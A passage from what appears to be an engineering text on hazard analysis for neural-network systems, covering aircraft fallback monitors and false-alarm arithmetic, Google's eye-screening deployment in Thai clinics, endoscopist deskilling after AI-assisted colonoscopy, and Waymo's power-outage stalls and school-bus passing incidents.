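A fallback can recover only from some conditions, so the switch to it must happen while the aircraft is still within them. For example, a fallback might be able to recover from pitch rates up to 10 degrees per second. If a faulty network accelerates the nose at 50 degrees per second squared, and detection and transfer take 0.1 seconds, the pitch rate rises by 5 degrees per second during the delay. The monitor must therefore trigger before the pitch rate passes 5 degrees per second. If a longer confirmation period raises the delay to 0.2 seconds, the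 pitch rate rises by the full 10 degrees per second, so the switch would have to start before the nose had moved.

The fallback must also be independent of the fault. If a broken airspeed sensor caused the network's error and the conventional controller reads the same sensor, the conventional controller will also act on bad data. The fallback also needs up-to-date internal values when it takes over, because a controller that has accumulated errors in the background while another was flying may begin with a large, unwanted command.

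Repeated switching is itself a hazard, because two controllers that are each stable can make an aircraft unstable if the system alternates between them at the wrong moments. Designers therefore set a stricter threshold for returning to the network than for leaving it, or require a person to re-engage it. Jacklin and colleagues note that after re-engagement, learning may have to restart in flight from different initial conditions and may then converge to a different solution than before.

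### One false alarm every three and a half hours

A monitor that runs 80 times a second makes 80 × 3,600 = 288,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, there will be on average 288,000 × 0.000001 = 0.288 false alarms an hour, or about one every three and a half hours.

The confidence tool's 95% range would be useless as an alarm limit at this speed, because even if it were perfectly accurate, 5% of the checks would fall outside it, or 14,400 an hour. To reduce that to one check in a million with normally distributed errors, the limit has to be about 4.9 standard deviations from the centre. Real errors often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers should measure the rate rather than calculate it.

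A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get about 200 false alarms annually. If the dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the pilot would encounter it about every 14 years, after nearly 2,900 false alarms. The pilot therefore has good reason to doubt any particular alarm. People in this position tend to respond more slowly, silence the alarm before checking it, or ask maintenance staff to raise the threshold.

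An automatic switch avoids the slow response, but every false alarm then causes an unnecessary change of controller. If one switch in a hundred happens when a lurch is dangerous, for example close to the ground or another aircraft, false alarms would cause a dangerous switch about every 350 hours, nearly 29 times as often as the fault itself occurs. The monitor could therefore make the aircraft less safe even if it detected every real fault.

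Designers can require several abnormal checks in a row before raising an alarm, as the floating limiter did. Requiring eight would make a false alarm almost impossible only if the checks were independent. Checks 12.5 milliseconds apart use nearly the same data, so a gust that triggers one will probably trigger the next seven. The requirement therefore reduces false alarms much less than it would with independent checks, and it adds a tenth of a second to the delay.

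Showing that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a false alarm is below one in a million per check, engineers need about 3 million independent checks without one, which takes more than 10 hours of operation. For a target of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without one. The true requirement is greater because neighbouring checks are not independent.

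### The alarm response as an operating procedure

If a person has to act on the monitor's alarm, controlling the hazard also depends on the written procedure. For a learning flight controller, the procedure should state who responds and how quickly, whether that person stops the learning or switches to the fallback, and what to check first. It should also prohibit switching by hand where the resulting lurch would be dangerous, unless leaving the network in control would be more dangerous. After the alarm, the crew needs a rule for re-engaging the network and must save its weights and inputs so that engineers can find the cause.

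Pilots should practise the response in a simulator, with false alarms at the expected rate. If every alarm in the test were real, the test would measure how pilots respond while they still trust the alarm. The calculation for the fallback must then include the pilot's response time. The pitch example left at most 0.2 seconds to spare, which is too short for any pilot to respond, so that alarm needs an automatic response. A person may be better suited to respond when confidence in the controller falls gradually over a minute.

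Writing the response into the operating procedures also brings it into the IEEE hazard task, whose required inputs do not include informal habits or software settings. If crews start to wait for a second alarm before acting, a reviewer can compare the logs with the written time limit and see that the control has weakened. The procedures should also cover changes to the alarm threshold. If a technician raises it after complaints about false alarms, this changes which faults the monitor can detect, so the procedure should require an engineer to update the hazard entry before the aircraft flies again.

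## Neural networks in clinics: unusable photographs and fading skills

When an aircraft's monitor disengages a network, conventional control laws take over, but in a clinic the fallback is usually a person. Researchers studied this arrangement in Thailand, where a network graded photographs of the eye, and in Poland, where another marked growths in the bowel. Both networks were fixed, so the hazards described here came from procedures, clinic conditions and staff rather than from the networks' learning.

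### Eye screening in Thailand before the network

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents this. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

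Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the nurses first sorted the photographs themselves. Most felt able to spot the disease but not to grade it. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days.

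*MIT Technology Review* puts the whole process at up to 10 weeks. The longer figure may include the time a photograph waited for its batch to fill.

### Lighting, connections and a fifth of the photographs

According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google built its model in 2016, and its partner Verily obtained the CE mark, the European product approval, in 2018. The approval also covered Thailand. The model identified signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under 10 minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

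Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google's researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. The developers had trained the network on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of their photographs.

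That figure is a share of photographs, and a patient normally has one taken of each eye. If a fifth of photographs fail and the failures are independent, 36% of patients have at least one rejected (1 − 0.8²). If a patient's two photographs always fail together, for example because the room is too bright, 20% of patients are affected. The true figure is probably between the two.

The clinics' internet connections caused a separate delay, because each photograph had to reach a remote server before the network could grade it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only 10 people in two hours. An accuracy test on stored photographs would not have revealed this delay.

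Poor photographs are a problem outside Thailand too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A network tested on photographs from eye clinics may therefore reject far more photographs in the places that need screening most.

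### A safety rule that caused unnecessary journeys

Under the original study protocol, patients whose photographs were rejected were automatically referred to an eye specialist. They had to go to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them past the threshold.

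The threshold controlled a real hazard, since a blur or a dark patch can hide disease. But it protects patients only if they go on to see the specialist. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the network rejects the photographs of 200, of whom 16 have sight-threatening disease. If the network graded the poor photographs anyway and missed a quarter of the cases, 4 people would go undiagnosed. If it rejected them all and 30% of the patients never travelled to the specialist, about 5 would go undiagnosed, and about 129 people without the disease would make the trip.

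These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds generally. Automatic referral prevents more missed disease than it causes only if the share of patients who fail to attend is smaller than the share of disease that the network would miss in poor photographs. Engineers can measure the network's miss rate in a laboratory, but attendance depends on distances, wages and bus services, so somebody has to measure it locally.

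Unnecessary referrals also use up appointments. With one retinal specialist for every 22,500 people with diabetes, a patient with advanced disease may have to wait behind people who were referred only because poor lighting made their photographs unusable.

Beede's team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists now reviewed each ungradable photograph together with the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if this seemed necessary. *MIT Technology Review* also reports that the team was considering training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, and adjusting the model to handle imperfect pictures better. A clinic has several ways to deal with an unusable photograph, and each brings a hazard of its own:

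| Response | What it prevents | Hazard it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the patient automatically | A poor photograph hiding disease | Some patients never attend; others fill appointments they don't need |
| Retake the photograph | A needless referral | The queue grows, and the second picture may be no better |
| Widen the pupil with drops | Dark photographs | The visit takes longer, and the patient's sight is blurred for a while |
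| Ask a specialist to review the photograph and records | A needless journey | The wait for a remote reading returns |
| Let the network grade it anyway | Delay | The network misses disease that the blur hides |

The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) summarises a trial in which 45% of 1,052 patients needed drops for a gradable photograph. After those patients received drops, 91.7% of all patients had one. Older patients needed drops more often and were more likely to have unusable photographs even with them, so a clinic with an older population should expect more rejections.

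The amended protocol removed much of the harm without any change to the network. A reviewer doing the IEEE hazard task could have found the problem on paper by comparing the original procedure with conditions in the clinics and asking what happens to patients whose photographs fail, and how many such patients there will be. Somebody would still have had to visit a clinic to learn that photographs failed for one in five patients.

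Beede reports that when the system worked, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers), and before the system arrived, several nurses had hoped it would back them up.

### The prospective trial and the programme since

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the network at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The dates suggest that this was the accuracy study that Beede's team accompanied, so it should not count as a test of the lessons from that team's work. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the network detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution.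 Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease.

The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. This figure combines retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. The trial is good evidence that the network reads usable photographs at least as well as specialists do, but it provides much less evidence about the routine around the network.

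Yuan and Lee (2022) raised this point in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial. They noted that Thailand's regular graders are not retina specialists, so a programme that relied on them to check the network might get worse results than the trial did. Nobody had yet shown that patients who got an immediate result were more likely to attend their referral. Slow connections and camera problems had no validated solutions, and treatment might not be available for the extra patients that screening found.

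In October 2024 Google licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and by then the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, according to HIT Consultant (2024). Google Research now describes partnerships in which patients receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. The number of screenings does not show how many patients left without a grade, and lighting, cameras and connections differ between clinics, so the hazard analysis should include the rejection rate at each site.

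### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Computer-aided detection runs a neural network on the video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

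In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how regular use of AI affects doctors' work without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

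The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
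|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds.

Other measures were less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). The doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare.

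The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more, so the five women account for roughly two thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres that had started with high rates. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

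### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, might be responsible.

Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The study counted only these diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than this count. The suspension could also have changed which patients came, and the researchers list it as a possible confounder.

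The patients did differ. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and more patients had sedation. The researchers argue that both changes would normally raise the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. This holds for the larger share of men, but sedation made no detectable difference in their own analysis. The patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age had the strongest effect, and the adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so it may not have removed all of age's influence. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

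An earlier pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so if the doctors and patients had not changed, detection in the examinations with AI might have reached about 36%. It was 25.3%, below the same doctors' unaided rate a few months before. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether the system was on or off. Either change would lower detection both with and without AI, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

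Budzyń and colleagues favour over-reliance on AI as the explanation for the decline. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, as if they were waiting for the marks. If this habit persists when doctors work without AI, randomised trials could overstate AI's benefit. A trial that compared only the unaided rate of 22.4% with the AI-assisted rate of 25.3% would show a gain of almost 3 points, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced.

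In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation. They argued that doctors who can leave part of a task to a reliable tool practise that part less and may give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied to their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses. They said rigorous trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

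### Later evidence from Norway, Japan and the United States

The most direct test so far found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure needs no laboratory result.

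The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside this range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different things. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

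The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is reassuring for a hospital that abandons AI, but a hospital whose system breaks down for one morning is in the Polish situation, because its doctors were using AI the day before. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI while they had it, perhaps because they paid little attention to the marks. If so, they would have kept doing their own searching.

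Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre in Yokohama, Japan, that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there alternated between working with and without AI for three years. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. This counts against the Polish finding because the exposure to AI was similar and lasted longer. However, doctors may also improve through practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

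*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests a different danger, that the AI's marks may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Doctors without AI found more large adenomas than doctors with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The patients were matched rather than randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a hospital that monitors only the overall detection rate would miss such an effect.

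The largest of these studies, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared 42 US veterans' facilities that had received the devices with 97 that had not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell slightly at the others, which supports the use of AI. The researchers describe the effect on doctors' skills as undetermined.

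Loss of skill is therefore a plausible hazard, with one study for it and two against. That is enough evidence to include it in a hazard analysis as a possible cause, with a plan for checking it.

### The operator as a fallback that can weaken

If the detection system fails, the doctor continues the examination unaided. A hazard analysis written before the system was introduced would list this as the fallback and could cite the doctors' past results as evidence. If the Polish finding is right, using the system makes that evidence out of date, even though no weight in the network has changed. On the Polish figures, the same doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided examinations than before the system was introduced.

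Whether the system still does more good than harm depends partly on how often it is unavailable. Let *a* be the gain in detection when AI is on and *d* the loss when it is off, both measured against the doctors' work before AI, and let *q* be the share of examinations without it. The average change is

(1 − q)a − qd

which is positive if *q* is below a/(a + d). With the American gain of 4.2 points and the Polish loss of 6.0, the limit is about 41%. A hospital whose system is down for 2% of examinations would still gain 4.0 points on average, although the patients in that 2% would be worse off than before. The example mixes two countries with very different starting rates. On the Polish figures alone, *a* is negative and no amount of downtime is low enough.

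Doctors are also the fallback while the system is running, because it cannot mark what the camera never shows. In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices do not warn the doctor when part of the bowel wall is poorly exposed.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the system off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit needs about 820 unaided examinations from each of the two periods it compares. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so one doctor would need almost five years to do that many. A department can pool its doctors' results, but this can hide a sharp drop in a few doctors' results.

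A test on recorded examinations with known growths would give an answer sooner. The entry below illustrates how a hospital might record the hazard, using the six fields from the swimming pool example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The doctor misses an adenoma in an examination without AI |
| Cause | Less practice at searching unaided (people); the system is down or switched off (environment) |
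| Operating conditions | AI in routine use at the hospital; any examination without it |
| Control | The doctor's own search; scheduled practice with AI off |
| Evidence | The department's unaided detection rate for the past year, by size of growth, with the dates and the software release |
| Assumption to watch | Each doctor's unaided score on recorded examinations stays within an agreed margin of the score before AI; the head of endoscopy checks it twice a year |

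The scores from before AI are the easiest for a hospital to lose, because once its doctors have used the system for a few months, nobody can measure how well they searched without it. The hospital therefore has to run the first test before switching the system on.

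## Waymo's driverless cars: power cuts and school buses

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about 70 remote staff on duty for some 3,000 driverless taxis, whereas a doctor who takes over from a detection system has one patient to attend to. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests for help than the staff could answer in time. During the same school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. A software update caused many of these incidents, but in at least one later case a remote worker had given the car a wrong answer.

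### Software releases and remote staff

Waymo's driving system uses neural networks to recognise what is around the car and predict what other road users will do. Waymo trains its networks partly on what its cars record. The company sends new software to the fleet in dated releases and traces faults to particular releases, which is consistent with the networks being updated periodically.

Waymo's software releases reach its fleet gradually. The one dated 20 August 2025 reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, according to the recall report Waymo later filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo can send an urgent hotfix outside the normal schedule, but that also takes days. Cars on the same street can therefore run different versions, and anyone investigating an incident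 has to find out which version the car was running.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 each remote agent on duty supported about 43 cars, and the fleet drove more than four million miles a week. The agents respond to requests sent by the cars and give advice, but they don't steer. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that some US-based staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, though Waymo said they had never done this outside training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reports that a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then called emergency services and gave the car directions to the kerb.

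Waymo's distinction between advice and control accurately describes who operates the brakes. It matters less when a car waits for an answer before moving, because the answer then determines what the car does.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some, the car stopped and sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

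Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". The checks had worked in smaller outages, but this time requests spiked, a backlog formed, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area. That averages about two long stops per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. If all the stops happened at dark signals, the cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five signals they crossed.

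At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative said only that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later listed at least three cars that had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

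The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its driverless car service at about 5:55 p.m. Its managers told the city's supervisors that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

Stopping and waiting for help is a reasonable fallback for one car that meets something confusing, but its safety depends on a quick answer and on other traffic being able to get round the car. The power cut undermined both conditions by multiplying the requests for help and jamming the streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to working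 out that order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports his view, since nothing suggests that a change in the networks' weights played any part, and the cars were following an outdated procedure written for a smaller fleet.

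### When requests outrun the staff

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the same procedure can work for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose that during an outage each moving car meets 12 dark signals an hour and sends a request at one in four of them, and that each request occupies an agent for one minute. The number of agents needed is

agents = N × d × q × h

where N is the number of moving cars, d the dark signals each meets per hour, q the share of signals at which it sends a request, and h the time per request in hours. With 20 agents available, the limit is 400 cars.

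| Cars in the outage | Requests per hour if all keep moving | Agents needed | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 2.5 | Almost none |
| 360 | 1,080 | 18 | About 17 seconds |
| 800 | 2,400 | 40 | About 19 minutes |

The 17-second figure is based on the standard queueing assumptions that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others. At 800 cars, requests arrive twice as fast as the agents can answer them, and about 160 cars are already standing after the first ten minutes. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the backlog levels off when 400 cars are standing and the other 400 are generating 1,200 requests an hour, which is exactly what 20 agents can handle. Each car then drives for 20 minutes and stands for 20.

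When the fleet grows from 360 to 800 cars, it little more than doubles, but the wait grows nearly seventyfold. A drill with 360 cars would have given the managers no reason to worry. In general, a shared pool of staff responds with almost no delay until nearly all of them are busy.

Averages from ordinary days are also misleading because one agent can support 43 cars only if they need help at different times, as they normally do. A power cut can leave them all needing help at once. Engineers therefore need to calculate the staff load for events that affect every car in a district, such as an outage, a flood or a mobile network failure, and repeat the calculation as the fleet grows. For the IEEE hazard task, fleet size is part of the operational environment, even if the streets and signals stay the same.

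### Replacing the confirmation check

An operator in this position can hire more agents, shorten each check or reduce the number of requests. Waymo mainly reduced requests. Its product director told supervisors that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, reducing the share of signals that lead to a request from one in four to one in twenty would cut the staff needed for 800 cars from 40 to 8.

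Waymo also reported more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. The SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity.

The new procedure should relieve the bottleneck, but it removes a control. Waymo presumably introduced the confirmation check because a car might misjudge a dark junction, for instance by missing a driver who isn't going to stop. The hazard analysis now has to record what prevents that error and the evidence that it does. Of the 7,000 crossings, only those the cars made without requesting confirmation are useful evidence here.

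The arrangement now also depends on somebody recognising the outage and sending the message. A car at the edge of the affected area, or at a signal that fails before the notice goes out, may still stop and wait. Two assumptions are therefore worth watching: how long the notice takes to reach the cars, and how long requests wait during the busiest five minutes of the day. A daily average would almost completely hide long waits in those five minutes.

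### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side, close to children getting off. A media report prompted the regulator to open an investigation in October (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Waymo's cars were then driving two million miles a week, so the regulator judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

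The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, found 19 incidents by 20 November. By late January the count had risen to 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

In its recall report, Waymo traces the problem to the August release, which changed how the driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. The system already had features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and these had been in place for some time without causing this problem. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

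The hazard came from the combination of changed prediction software and unchanged priority-vehicle features, so an engineer who reviewed only one of them could have missed it. The update made the network or its surrounding code differ from the version that had been analysed, while the buses, the roads and the law stayed the same. Waymo did not specify in its report whether the update changed trained weights, conventional code or both. Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped, because the buses looked as they always had.

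Waymo's monitoring detected an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded too soon. Its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix that makes the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. The hotfix reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

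This explanation may not cover every pass. The faulty release was not in wide use until mid-September, but Atlanta's count starts in May, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses* reports that Austin's videos go back to the first week of classes in August. Some of the earlier passes probably had another cause, which the hotfix would have left in place unless one of its other school-bus improvements also fixed it.

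### After the hotfix

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Since the rollout took until 17 November, some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old version. An operator that tells a school or a fire service about a fix should give the date the last car received it.

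On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. It believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and claimed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

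The best-documented case after the update happened in Austin at 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the preliminary facts:

1. A bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
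3. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
4. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, and then an agent in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Here the car had stopped correctly and safely, and the human check then led it to commit a violation. The hotfix could not have prevented this unless it also allowed the car to overrule the agent. The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's answer, so it could have come from a poor view, haste or a badly worded prompt.

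Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, which somewhat supports the company's comparison with human drivers. But the comparison sets a low standard for a fleet whose owner can correct every car at once.

A wrong "yes" in this exchange keeps an empty car waiting for another minute, but a wrong "no" sends it past children. A procedure could therefore require a second agent to confirm every "no", although two agents looking at the same video would still share some mistakes. The rule would also add to the staff's workload, and requiring a second agent to confirm every answer would have made the San Francisco backlog worse. It makes more sense to require double confirmation only for the few questions on which a wrong answer could kill somebody.

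Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). The board has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The investigation opened in January 2026, so the report would come in 2027 or early 2028.

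In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the hotfix complete. The published counts from Austin and Atlanta can't account for that majority, since Austin had already recorded 19 of its incidents by 20 November 2025. NHTSA must have counted others, perhaps from Waymo's own records, but the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents mostly happened between November and March, or if they led to no citation.

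### A software fix or a restriction on service

The Austin dispute was about two ways of controlling the same hazard. A software fix keeps the service running but depends on a correct diagnosis. If there are three causes and the engineers have found only one, the fix leaves the other two in place. It is also a new release, so it can introduce new faults.

Keeping the cars parked during the school run stops them from passing school buses, whether the cause would have been a bad prediction or a remote agent's mistake. Compliance is easy to check because the cars' logs show whether any of them moved during those hours. The restriction the district requested would have taken effect the next morning, without anyone first having to understand the software.

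The requested restriction would have disrupted service considerably, as it covered 8 hours and 10 minutes of each school day, or about a quarter of the week, including both rush hours. Some passengers would have travelled instead in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. The restriction would not have covered a bus on an evening trip. A narrower rule could have kept the cars off streets with bus stops when buses use them, but it would have depended on an accurate timetable.

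Waymo has accepted restrictions in other cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that could make its cars slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads and then drive into it. According to the report, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while its engineers worked on a remedy. When cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and within days the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

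In Austin, by contrast, Waymo thought it already had the fix. That was a defensible reason for not restricting service in early December, when the rollout had been complete for less than three weeks and the last citation Waymo had linked to the fault dated from 14 November. The reason became much weaker in January, when further passes showed that the diagnosed fault was not the only cause. A temporary restriction then would have protected pupils while the investigators looked for the other causes.

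### What a clean record can prove

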